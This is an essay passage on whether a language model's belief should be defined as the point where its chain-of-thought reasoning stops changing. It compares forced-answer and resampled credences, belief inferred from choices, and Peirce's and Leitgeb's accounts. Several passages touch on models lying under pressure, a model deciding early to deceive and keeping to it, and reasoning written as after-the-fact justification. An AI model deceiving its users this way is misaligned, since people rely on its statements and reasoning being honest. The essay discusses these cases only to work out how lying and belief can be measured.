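# Should a model's belief be defined as where its reasoning stops changing?

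## The proposal and the terms it needs

Large language models produce text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Many current models write out their working before they reply. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and on hard mathematics questions it can run past 100,000 tokens. According to *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a trace can help a model because each extra token adds computation and because written steps break a hard problem into easier ones. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. Here it mostly means the length of the trace.

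A model's opinion can change as it reasons. Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a claim a credence, and write it as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A model might give a claim a credence of 0.70 before reasoning, 0.85 halfway through the trace and 0.01 at the end. Anyone who wants to say what the model believes has to pick one of these numbers, or some function of them. One proposal is to define the model's belief as the settled point, which is the answer or credence that further reasoning no longer changes.

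No published work seems to state the proposal in quite this form, so there is no standard wording to settle the hard cases, but its parts are common. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe models that keep reasoning after their beliefs have "effectively stabilized", though they don't argue that a stable answer is a belief. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) studies what happens to a model's answers when it answers the same question several times in a row. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) borrows the idea of reflective equilibrium to describe where a process of making a model's outputs consistent might end. A person is in reflective equilibrium when their general principles and their judgments about cases no longer conflict.

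### Reading a credence in the middle of a trace

A trace doesn't state the model's credences, so to find out where a model stands partway through, researchers cut the trace off, close the reasoning and make the model answer. This is called a forced answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) was an early use of the method, but its aim was to test whether the model relied on its written reasoning. It cut each trace back to nothing, then to one sentence, then to two, and so on, and asked the question again each time with only that much reasoning in place. If the answer stopped changing before the end of the trace, the remaining text looked like justification after the fact.

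Datta and colleagues force a model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning, and Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, does so after every 2,048 tokens. Lorup closes the trace, adds the words "The final answer is" and lets the model complete the line with its most likely continuation. Each forced answer takes only about 48 more tokens.

For a yes-or-no claim, the forced answer also provides the probability that the model gives to "yes" when it has to reply. The credence measured this way after t steps of reasoning is c_t, so c_0 is the credence before any reasoning and c_T is the credence at the last step, T.

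Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, take the reading another way. They cut the trace at some point and have the model finish it many times independently. The share of continuations that end in a given answer estimates the probability that the model will reach that answer from the cut, whereas a forced answer shows what the model would say if it had to answer there. Bachmann and colleagues use the same method with 128 continuations per cut, but count only the correct answer.

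The difference between resampled and forced-answer credences matters for studying drift. Suppose a model has a 0.4 chance, after step t, of ending at "yes". Some next steps would raise that chance and others would lower it, but by the law of total expectation, the average over all possible next steps, weighted by their probabilities, must be 0.4. A resampled credence therefore has the martingale property by construction, meaning that its expected future value equals its present one, so it has no predictable drift. A forced-answer credence may or may not have this property, so it is the one to use when testing whether a model's confidence drifts in a predictable direction.

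### Three versions

"Further reasoning no longer changes it" is loose enough to cover at least three definitions.

The simplest version, which I'll call the fixed-answer version, concerns answers and a single trace. If a_t is the forced answer after step t, the settled point is the smallest t for which a_t, a_(t+1) and so on up to a_T are all the same, and the belief is the answer they share. Lorup defines the point where an answer is "fixed" the same way. Datta and colleagues find it by looking for the last place where two neighbouring forced answers differ; everything after that place is settled.

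The settled point can depend on how often one reads the model's answer. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, Datta and colleagues found about three brief flips per trace, in which the answer changed for at most three sentences and then went back. Someone who reads every 2,048 tokens will miss many of these flips, and can place the settled point earlier than someone who reads every sentence of the same trace. Datta and colleagues smooth out the flips by accepting a new answer only once it has held for several sentences in a row. This is sensible for saving tokens, but it makes the settled point depend partly on a choice by the person measuring.

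The steady-credence version tracks a number instead of an answer and lets it vary within a margin ε, say 0.05. The credence settles at the first step t for which every later credence lies within ε of c_t, the credence at step t. This version can disagree with the fixed-answer version in both directions. A credence that hovers between 0.48 and 0.52 is steady, even though the answer may flip at every step. If the credence instead climbs slowly from 0.55 to 0.99, the answer is "yes" throughout, but the credence settles only when it reaches 0.94.

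Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues define a similar notion, commitment, as the first point from which one answer's probability stays above some threshold, such as 0.8, for the rest of the reasoning. A model that settles on a credence of 0.6, perhaps because the evidence is mixed, has a steady credence but never reaches commitment. Steady credence seems better for defining belief, since being unsure is a legitimate state of opinion. Commitment is easier to test, though, because it is undefined when no answer stays above the threshold, and a definition that can fail to apply is easier to test.

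Both versions describe one trace, and a model that samples its words at random will write a different trace next time. The averaged version therefore draws many traces, takes the settled credence from each and averages them:

b = (c^(1) + c^(2) + … + c^(N)) / N

where c^(i) is the settled credence of trace i. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) works with a near relative, the total probability of an answer summed over every reasoning trace that leads to it. If each trace ends in a flat yes or no, scored 1 or 0, the two come to the same thing. They also equal the resampled credence at step 0. So on this version the belief is, in a sense, there before the reasoning starts, as a fact about where the reasoning would lead.

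The proposal depends on what "further" reasoning includes. If it includes only the steps the model wrote, the fixed-answer version always returns a settled point, because every finite trace has either a last change of answer or no change at all. That point may be the very last step. The steady-credence version always returns one too. The proposal therefore has content only if further reasoning includes reasoning the model could have done but didn't, either past its natural stop (where it ends the trace by itself) or past a limit that someone imposed.

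This distinction matters in practice. Lorup gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, a thinking budget of about 32,000 tokens on 1,276 hard problems. The model reached the limit on 213 of them and had to answer at that point. When Lorup extended those 213 traces to 80,000 tokens, the model got a net 32 more problems right, so at least 32 of the answers it gave at the limit changed with further reasoning.

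### Is 391 prime?

The versions are easier to compare with an example, in which a model has to say whether 391 is prime and tries one divisor after another. The numbers below are invented.

| Step | What the trace adds | Credence that 391 is prime | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing yet | 0.70 | prime |
| 1 | 3 does not divide it | 0.85 | prime |
| 2 | 7 does not divide it | 0.84 | prime |
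| 3 | 11 does not divide it | 0.85 | prime |
| 4 | 13 does not divide it | 0.86 | prime |
| 5 | 391 = 17 × 23 | 0.01 | not prime |
| 6 | the multiplication checks out | 0.01 | not prime |

On the fixed-answer version, the settled point is step 5 and the belief is "not prime". With a margin of 0.05, the steady-credence version agrees. But before step 5, someone watching the trace live would have seen five identical answers in a row and four credences within 0.02 of each other. By any ordinary standard, the reasoning would have looked settled, even though the answer was about to change.

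Arithmetic shows that the question is still open at the plateau. A composite number below 400 must have a prime factor below 20, and after 13 the model still has 17 and 19 to try. The credences alone don't show this, because they measure only how confident the model is, not which checks remain.

Now suppose the model doesn't always get that far. In 90 traces out of 100, it tries 17 and ends at 0.01. In the other 10, it stops after 13 and ends at 0.86. The averaged version gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.86, or about 0.10. This is a fair summary of the model's prospects, but no single trace ends near it. In the 10 traces that go wrong, the forced answer is "prime" from the start, so the fixed-answer version puts their settled point at step 0, earlier than in the traces that go right.

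Resampling gives yet another reading. If nine in ten traces go on to find 17 × 23, the forecast that the model will end by answering "prime" is about 0.10 at step 0 and stays near there throughout the plateau, while the forced-answer credence stays at 0.85. Neither reading is a mistake, because they measure different things. A claim that "the model's belief was stable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which measure it refers to.

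Real traces can be at least this uneven. Bachmann and colleagues tracked the chance of a correct ending in traces that did end correctly, using problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. In all six models they tested, the chance rose steadily in fewer than half of these traces. In the rest, it fell at times, often because the model tried a promising approach that didn't work.

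### Why anyone would want such a definition

A model's first reply can miss what the model is able to work out, which is a problem for the obvious alternative of treating that reply as its belief. The essay *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had to answer fairly easy competition problems immediately, with no written reasoning. It got 45% right. Adding meaningless filler before the answer, such as counting numbers, raised this to 51%. Since the filler contains no argument, the extra computation must have helped. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the same ability on 43 benchmarks. Its measure is how long a person would typically need for tasks that a model gets right half the time without written reasoning.

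If a model says 391 is prime when rushed, but can show within a few lines that it isn't, it seems odd to report the rushed reply as its view. We let people take back a first guess too.

Tests of honesty give a more practical reason to define belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that the listener accept it. To find out what the model believes, they ask about the same fact three times without any pressure to deceive, adding two indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. They then compare the answers with what the model says under a prompt designed to tempt it to lie. If the neutral answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. If the belief is consistent but false, they count it as inaccurate, which they treat separately from dishonesty.

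Whether a model has lied can depend on which credence counts as its belief. Suppose the model in the example is writing publicity for a textbook that lists 391 as a prime, and it repeats that claim. It has made an honest mistake if its belief is c_0, which is 0.70, but it has lied if its belief is the settled credence of 0.01.

Reasoning can also change the statement that a test compares with the model's belief. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that letting models deliberate tends to make their answers more honest, and that they often reach the answer long before the trace ends. So a test that allows reasoning when it elicits the belief, but not when it elicits the statement, may record a lie when the two differ only because the model had less time to think. If there is a point where the model's reasoning settles, it would at least give such tests a fixed standard.

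### Four tests

The question of *existence* is whether the model's credence settles, and stays settled when the model reasons past the point where it would have stopped. If the credence keeps drifting or swinging between two answers, then on this proposal the model has no belief about the claim. That might be the right result for a few hard questions, but it would be a poor one for most.

Even if a model's reasoning settles on an answer, it might settle on a different one on the next run. We can fairly require *sameness across runs* of anything we call the model's belief, rather than the result of one conversation. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) sampled several stretches of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each stretch. For a given case, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from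 differences between the stretches of reasoning. The models hadn't necessarily finished reasoning, so this doesn't show that settled credences vary as much, but we can't safely assume that they agree across runs.

The 391 example was built to raise the test of *recognisability*. A settled point is defined by all the steps that follow it, which an observer in the middle of a trace hasn't seen. Lorup could locate the point only by working back from the finished trace. Philosophically, it seems right that a belief may exist even if nobody can detect it. But an honesty test needs a belief it can detect, so in practice an unrecognisable belief would be nearly as bad as no belief at all.

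The last test is *power to explain behaviour*. People attribute beliefs because they help to predict what someone will do. Someone who believes it will rain, for example, takes an umbrella. Smolin and Wilder tested this by asking each model about 500 cases in each of three areas (screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden villain in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments). They used 16 different prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From part of the replies they inferred a single number per case, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the outcomes correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

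So it is possible to get a number that behaves like a belief, at least for simple decisions with one unknown, but that number isn't necessarily the settled credence. Smolin and Wilder inferred theirs from a spread of replies, without waiting for anything to settle. They also found that evidence from one stretch of reasoning generally predicted decisions made after that same stretch better than decisions made after another. This is awkward for the averaged version, because an average over traces may describe the model overall, but a given decision seems to depend on the specific reasoning that came before it.

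### What a model believes and what it ought to believe

The proposal defines a model's belief as the credence at which its reasoning stops changing. This is easily confused with the advice that a model should reason until its credence stops changing and only then reply. The advice would be bad if long reasoning often led models to abandon correct answers, but the definition could still be right. The model would then believe something false after having been right earlier. The definition could also fail while the advice remained good, if further reasoning always improved the answer but the credence never settled.

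The definition does not require a settled answer to be true. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes two models answering a question about a story. In the story, a character moves a logbook to the cockpit, though it belongs in the passenger cabin. The correct answer is the cabin. QwQ-32B reasoned briefly, chose the cockpit, and was so consistent when resampled that it scored 1.000 for confidence. DeepSeek-R1-8B reasoned for much longer, answered correctly, and scored 0.535. In Lorup's larger-scale figures, wrong answers settle nearly as early as right ones. On the hard problems that Qwen3.5-9B finished, 59% of its reasoning came after the answer had stopped changing when it was wrong, compared with 65% when it was right.

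A stable false belief is still a belief, and the study of honesty has to treat it as one. If only true settled points counted as beliefs, a model could never be sincerely mistaken, and we would lose the distinction Ren and colleagues draw between inaccuracy and dishonesty.

The separation isn't complete, however. Wilder, in an essay on whether language models have beliefs, argues that one can't ascribe beliefs without some standard of what a rational agent ought to believe, because any behaviour becomes reasonable if one can credit the agent with strange enough beliefs and desires. If a model states that 391 is composite and then bets heavily that it is prime, one could say that it believes 391 is composite and wants to lose money. To rule that out, one has to assume that beliefs and actions fit together roughly as they should.

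This is a good argument, and it means that the fourth test must involve norms. But those norms govern how a belief should connect with choices, evidence and other beliefs, and don't require the belief to be correct. A model that stops after trying 13, puts 0.86 on "prime" and bets accordingly meets the standard about choices well enough. It believes that 391 is prime, even though it ought to have tried 17.

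## Rival definitions of a model's belief

A model's belief could instead be defined as the answer it would give before reasoning, or as what it does afterward. Researchers have worked out both definitions in more detail than the one based on where reasoning stops changing.

### Belief as readiness to say yes

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) connect the probabilities a language model assigns to tokens with its credence in a claim. Their Minimal Assent Connection uses the probability that the model immediately replies "yes" to the question "Is it the case that p?"

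The probability of "yes" would usually understate the credence. The model might agree by saying "sure" or "indeed", so Hofweber and colleagues add up the probabilities of all assenting replies, as(p), and of all dissenting ones, ds(p). Some probability also goes to replies that do neither, such as a refusal to discuss the subject, and they leave these out:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a model gives probability 0.6 to assenting replies, 0.2 to dissenting ones and 0.2 to everything else. Its credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. In practice, they suggest, counting only "yes" and "no" may be close enough. The measure is then nearly the same as c_0, the forced-answer credence before any reasoning, so it gives 0.70 for the model that was asked whether 391 is prime.

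The formula doesn't assume that the model is rational. A model could have a credence of 0.75 that 391 is prime and 0.40 that it isn't, and Hofweber and colleagues would call these real but incoherent credences. This seems right, since a definition that guaranteed coherence couldn't help anyone find out whether models are coherent. Defining belief as the settled point also allows incoherence, because a model could reason about each claim separately and settle on answers that conflict.

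Having such a number is also not enough for having beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues hold that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. If a model is trained only to continue text, its states function properly whenever they predict the text well, whether or not the text is true. Training that rewards truthful answers can make truth part of their function too, and Hofweber and colleagues think the states might be beliefs only then.

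They also say that the formula captures only revealed belief, the belief shown in the model's answers. It fails for a model that has learned to lie, because it would record the lie as the belief. The settled point has the same weakness when it is measured with forced answers, because a model that decides early to deceive and sticks to it also has a settled answer.

Keeling and Street consider and reject the same formula in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024). "Yes" and "no" count because they express an attitude to the claim, while a stray word like "triangle" doesn't. But "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" also express attitudes, and there is no obvious way to combine a probability of 0.70 for "yes" with one of 0.12 for "probably". In the example above, 0.75 looks reasonable if the leftover 0.2 consists of refusals to answer, but too high if it consists of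 "unlikely".

Hofweber and colleagues leave phrases such as "I am certain" and "probably" out of their measure of credence so that they can check whether a model that says "I am certain" really has a high credence. Counting the phrase towards the credence would spoil that check. This reasoning works for "I am certain that p", which is assent to p with a comment attached, but less well for "probably", which is often just the best answer.

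Keeling and Street's other objection seems harder to answer. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" mean the same thing, yet a model can give "yes" a different probability for each. The formula then yields a separate credence for each wording instead of one for the claim. Defining belief as the point where reasoning stops changing might avoid this problem, if reasoning that starts from different wordings tends to end in the same place.

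Another problem with counting answers over many runs is that the counts depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. If "yes" is three times as likely as "no" at a temperature of 1, it is nine times as likely at 0.5 and about 1.7 times as likely at 2. The same model would therefore have a credence of 0.75, 0.90 or 0.63, depending on the temperature the user picked. Keeling and Street think a temperature of 1 is the least arbitrary choice, since developers typically train at that value, but they say nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should track a credence. Temperature also affects the averaged version of the settled point, because the traces it averages are samples.

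Some researchers do not use the hidden state. In *Martingale Score* (2025), a second model reads the reasoning and scores the belief it expresses. Keeling and Street conclude that models plausibly have credences but that the evidence is inconclusive. They wrote in July 2024, before most of the work on models' choices.

### Belief as what explains the choices

Decision theorists have long inferred people's beliefs from what they choose. Smolin and Wilder get their degree of belief, z, in the same way, treating every reply as noisy evidence of it. For a yes-or-no decision j, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, they assume that

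log-odds of acting = α_j + β_j × log-odds of z

where the log-odds of a probability x is log(x / (1 − x)). The constant α_j captures how ready the model is to act, and β_j, which must be positive, how sharply its choice responds to its belief. With invented values of 1.39 and 2, a model with a belief of 0.20 screens the patient 20% of the time. At a belief of one third it screens half the time, and at 0.50 it screens 80% of the time. When a prompt asks for a probability instead, the formula has the reported number scatter around z itself, which keeps z on the scale of a probability.

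Smolin and Wilder estimate the constants from one set of cases and test the predictions on another. They also tried two hidden numbers per case instead of one, and more flexible curves, but neither improved the predictions.

For the best models, collecting sixteen replies is unnecessary, because a single reported probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance (above chance) that the full set gave. Keeling and Street worry that any one report is a random draw from the many the model could have given. This is true, but strong models' draws seem to be similar on these tasks. Weaker models' reports were worse summaries of their replies.

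Weaker models also responded to how Smolin and Wilder framed a decision. The same rule can be framed as acting whenever the probability is at least a third, as treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or as accepting a bet that wins two points or loses one. When the decision was framed as a bet, weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief before they would act. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

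*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test of whether a model's reported probability could be the belief behind its decision. If it is, then once we know the report, knowing the decision should not help us predict whether the patient is sick. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 30% chance of disease. If the ones it chooses to treat have the disease more often than the rest, the model was using information that its report left out. Yamin and colleagues found such information in diagnosis tasks from four medical settings, though little of it in the strongest models. The test requires no assumption about how the model weighs the possible outcomes.

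In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions, first without and then with the option of not answering. A model's confidence in the first round strongly predicted whether it would decline to answer in the second. Prediction alone can't show that confidence causes the choice, so in one model, Gemma 3 27B, they also altered the internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) along a direction that separated confident from unconfident answers. The model declined less often when they boosted confidence and more often when they suppressed it.

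Three of the four models had to answer within three tokens, so they couldn't reason in writing first. This is good evidence that the credence a model has before reasoning can already guide what it does, which is the Minimal Assent Connection or something close to it. But Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after they accounted for the probability of the chosen answer. The internal activations held more information about confidence than either measure, so neither number captured the whole state.

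Smolin and Wilder's z differs from the immediate credence because their prompts ask for reasoning before each reply. It is closest to the averaged version of the settled point, because each of the sixteen replies follows its own reasoning. It also shares that version's weakness, because in the one run in ten where the model misses the factorization 17 × 23, it would bet on "prime" despite a low z.

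The settled-point proposal and Smolin and Wilder's definition can also differ on whether a model has a belief at all. A model whose credence never stops changing has no settled point, but it still has a belief in Smolin and Wilder's sense, provided its choices fit together. If a model's reasoning settles on a credence that has no influence on its choices, that credence is a belief under the settled-point proposal but not under theirs.

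### A less certain belief and a better choice

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* that reasoning did not improve a model's choices by making its beliefs sharper. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, move through a maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. At every step the model saw the whole maze, reasoned, and chose one of four directions.

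Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs by training activation probes, small classifiers that read information from the model's activations. The probes decoded a probability for each possible situation, defined by where the model was, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. The researchers also inferred how much the model valued each situation from its moves. Their belief-action gap is the expected value the model loses by making its actual move instead of the best move given the decoded belief.

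| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the moves fitted the decoded belief better, even though that belief had become less certain. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and is zero when all the weight lies on one possibility. In one decision that Okcu and colleagues illustrate, the belief's entropy rose from 0.261 to 1.572, while the expected loss from the chosen move, compared with the best move in each possible situation, fell from 2.386 to 0.205.

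This does not necessarily refute defining a model's belief as the point where its reasoning stops changing, because a credence can settle at an uncertain value. But it counts against treating growing certainty as a sign that a belief is forming.

This result may also reflect the probes more than the model. They read activations from the last few tokens before the move, which may mostly concern the move itself, leaving less to decode about the model's position. Okcu and colleagues caution that a probe shows which information is available but doesn't give direct access to beliefs. Their estimates of value were also rough, predicting 29.2% of unseen moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, where guessing would get 25%. When they asked the model directly about its situation, its uncertainty fell slightly around the point where it committed to a move, from 0.392 to 0.336 bits. Two reasonable measures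 of belief therefore gave opposite results, although they compared different moments.

I find another result from the same study more troubling for the proposal. In forced answers, the preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the trace, after six switches on average. The fixed-answer version places the model's belief at that point. But the preferred move changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes came with a change in the correctness of any of six reports about the current situation. In three cases the model correctly reported a wall in its path but still walked into it.

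The settled answer therefore looks more like a decision than an opinion about the maze. One could reply that the model had settled on the claim "up is the best move", which is a kind of belief. But the proposal then needs a way to identify which claim a settled answer concerns, and when an agent is choosing what to do, we can't identify the claim from the answer alone.

### Beliefs that move with the conversation

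A model's answers also depend on the text already in its context. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a long discussion or reading. They recorded each model's stated belief, as a choice between two opposing statements, and its behaviour in a task where each available action implied a position.

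After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs and 40.6% of its behaviour. After reading political texts, Grok 4 had changed 27.2% of its stated beliefs and 23.3% of its behaviour. Both models date from 2025. Geng and colleagues chose debate questions on which different developers' models often disagree, so more ordinary opinions may well change less.

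Stated belief and behaviour didn't always change together. In the debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9% of its stated beliefs but 40.0% of its behaviour. When one model tried to persuade another over two to ten rounds, most of the change in stated belief came early, while behaviour went on changing as the conversation grew longer. An observer who tracked only the answers would have concluded that the belief had settled while the model's choices were still changing.

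The changes also don't look much like a response to evidence. When Geng and colleagues blanked out the 200 sentences most relevant to each question in some conservative texts, Grok 4's stated beliefs still shifted in 90% of cases, the same rate as before. Results for progressive texts were less regular. The general framing of the texts the model read seems to have mattered more than their arguments.

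Any of these definitions can allow for beliefs that change with context by attributing a belief to a model in a particular context. But doing so weakens the settled-point definition more than the others, because that definition was meant to offer a fixed standard. If a long conversation changes where a model's reasoning settles, we can't use the settled point from a fresh conversation to determine what the model believes 50 pages later.

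### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards, rather than a formula, for when it is useful to call an internal representation a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about matters where the model ought to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it respects logic and probability, and doesn't change when someone rephrases the claim.
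- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- *Use*: the model draws on it, in the way one draws on a belief, to work out what to say.

Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own to define a model's belief. Other researchers had trained activation probes to tell true statements from false ones with high accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently picked up something that coincided with truth in the original sentences. Coherence is too easy to satisfy, since a probe that tracked what most Westerners believe, rather than what the model believes, could also produce a fairly coherent set of answers.

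The list doesn't require a belief to survive further thought. Herrmann and Levinstein do discuss stability over time and suggest that some beliefs should perhaps persist as new information arrives within a conversation, but they leave the question open. They note that philosophers agree much more about what makes beliefs coherent at one moment than about how beliefs at different moments should be related.

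Of the four standards, the settled point does well on uniformity, because the same procedure works for any question. It doesn't guarantee coherence, as the case of conflicting settled answers showed. Wrong answers settle nearly as early as right ones, but this isn't a serious failure of accuracy, since Herrmann and Levinstein ask for accuracy only on questions the model should be able to answer. Use is the hardest standard to meet, because the settled point describes how a series of answers behaves, and the model needn't contain anything that represents it.

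There is still some reason to think that stability provides information that a credence doesn't. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how well models' beliefs persist, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. The probability a model gave to a statement predicted a meaningful share of its stability, but some statements were more or less stable than their probability suggested, and these tended to be the same statements across models. Two claims with equal credences can therefore differ in how firmly a model holds them. Neither the Minimal Assent Connection nor Smolin and Wilder's z measures that difference.

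### One model, several verdicts

The invented model from the 391 example shows how far the definitions can diverge.

| Definition | Credence that 391 is prime | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal Assent Connection | about 0.70 | comparing many claims cheaply; predicting replies given without reasoning |
| Settled credence, in a run that tries 17 | 0.01 | judging what the model says after that reasoning |
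| Settled credence, in a run that stops at 13 | 0.86 | explaining a mistake made in that run |
| Average of settled credences | about 0.10 | forecasting how the model will do over many runs |
| Belief inferred from choices | probably low | predicting decisions; checking whether reports can be trusted |
| Herrmann and Levinstein's standards | none until someone finds a suitable representation | looking for beliefs that a model's replies might hide |

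Whether the model lied in its publicity for the textbook seems to depend on what reasoning it did before writing. If it had already found the factors, 17 and 23, the line looks dishonest. If it wrote the line without reasoning, it would be harsh to call it a lie just because a minute's work would have found them.

In both cases the relevant credence depends on the reasoning the model actually did. The settled point also depends on steps the model could have taken but didn't, which is a problem because a model can't act on a conclusion it never reached.

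## Belief as the end of inquiry in philosophy and logic

The idea that belief is where thinking stops dates from the 1870s. The American philosopher Peirce wrote in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) that doubt starts thought and that thought stops when it reaches belief. The doubt can be tiny. Peirce imagines choosing whether to pay a streetcar fare with a nickel or five pennies, and he counts the hesitation as a doubt and the choice as a belief.

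Peirce holds that we are aware of a belief, that it ends the irritation of doubt, and that it sets up a habit, meaning a rule for how to act. He considers the habit most important, so he counts two beliefs as the same if they would lead to the same actions in all possible circumstances, however different they feel. He calls belief "thought at rest", though the rest is brief because acting on a rule raises new doubts.

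In the maze experiment, the answer a model settled on looked more like a decision about where to move than an opinion about the maze. This is less of a problem for the settled-point proposal on Peirce's account, which counts even choosing a coin as a belief. But belief for Peirce is a habit, and a habit has to hold on more than one occasion, so a model's belief must stay the same across runs. If a model settles on "prime" for 391 in one trace and "not prime" in the next, it has no single habit that could be its belief about the number.

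For Peirce, too, a belief begins when someone actually stops doubting, even if another hour of thought would bring the doubt back. Only his account of truth depends on what would happen if inquiry continued. He defines the truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". His example is the speed of light, which investigators measure in different ways. Their results differ at first but converge as the methods improve. Peirce admits that human perversity might postpone agreement indefinitely, and that people might accept an arbitrary claim for as long as humanity lasts. The claim would still not be true, because enough investigation would overturn it.

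Peirce explains truth by what investigators would eventually conclude. The settled-point proposal similarly defines a model's belief by what the model would conclude if it kept reasoning, but without most of what made the "would" plausible in Peirce's account. Peirce's investigators keep making observations, and "a force outside of themselves" pushes them towards the same conclusion. A model that reasons alone has only its training and its prompt, so its end point may just reflect a quirk of either.

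Peirce also did not think that settling an opinion was an achievement in itself. Misak (2006), in *Reflections on Inquiry and Truth Arising from Peirce's Method*, quotes his later summary of a paper from November 1877. It starts with bad ways of settling opinions, first by sheer will, which can leave a stubborn person with many settled beliefs, and then by submitting to authority. It arrives at truth only later.

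### Surviving new information

Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, asks more of a belief than that doubt has stopped. A rational belief needs a high credence that stays high whatever the believer learns, provided that the news is compatible with what she believes. To make this exact, treat a proposition A as the set of possibilities in which it is true. A is stable if

P(A | B) > 1/2 for every B that is compatible with A and has P(B) > 0

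where P(A | B) is the credence in A after learning B. A rational person's beliefs are then one stable proposition and everything that follows from it.

Suppose that one of four people wrote an unsigned letter, and that someone's credences are 0.45 for Ann, 0.35 for Ben, 0.15 for Cal and 0.05 for Dee. The proposition "Ann or Ben wrote it" has a credence of 0.80. Of all the evidence compatible with that proposition, learning that Ann did not write the letter would lower its credence the most. That leaves 0.35 for Ben and 0.20 for Cal and Dee together, so the credence falls to 0.35 / 0.55, or about 0.64. This is still above one half, so the proposition is stable. In general, a proposition that is not certain is stable exactly when each possibility it includes is more probable than all the possibilities it excludes put together.

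On this theory, a high credence isn't enough for belief. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, the credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.99. Learning that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2 would cut it to 0.50, so the proposition isn't stable. One can therefore believe something at a credence of 0.80 and not believe something else at 0.99.

The verdict depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. Someone who distinguishes only "ticket 1 wins" from "another ticket wins" has no intermediate news to consider, so her 0.99 is stable. Settled points have a similar weakness, since their place in a trace can depend on how often someone reads the answer. The verdict also depends on the threshold, and *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* replaces the one half with any number r from one half up. At r = 0.7, "Ann or Ben" fails, while "Ann, Ben or Cal" passes because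 its worst case is 0.15 / 0.20, or 0.75.

Uneven lotteries cause more trouble for Leitgeb's theory. If the four numbers are the chances of four raffle tickets, the theory allows the belief that the third and fourth tickets will lose, though the only evidence is the odds. Many philosophers think that odds alone never justify an outright belief. The theory can avoid this result by raising the threshold for lotteries, but then what counts as a belief depends mostly on whatever sets the threshold.

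Stability in this sense concerns new information, whereas the settled point concerns reasoning without any. Anyone who knows the present credences can check stability immediately. An ideal probabilistic reasoner gains nothing from reasoning without new information, because it already gives every logical truth a credence of 1 and would have given "391 is prime" a credence of zero from the start.

The two conditions can disagree about real reasoners. After the invented model has tried 13, its credence that 391 is prime is 0.86. If "prime" and "not prime" are the only possibilities it distinguishes, "391 is prime" is stable in Leitgeb's sense. One step later, the model discovers that 17 divides 391, and its credence falls to 0.01. Leitgeb's condition permits this because a belief has to survive only information compatible with it, and the discovery is incompatible with 391 being prime. The settled-point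 proposal is much more demanding, because it requires a belief to survive anything the model could work out, including any refutation. Whether a belief meets that requirement can't be determined from the model's present credences.

### Credences in the middle of a deliberation

If a belief is whatever attitude reasoning ends in, the credences that come earlier must be some other kind of attitude. Staffel, in *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes* (2019), calls them transitional attitudes, as opposed to terminal attitudes, which a person reaches when she thinks she has finished working out what her evidence shows.

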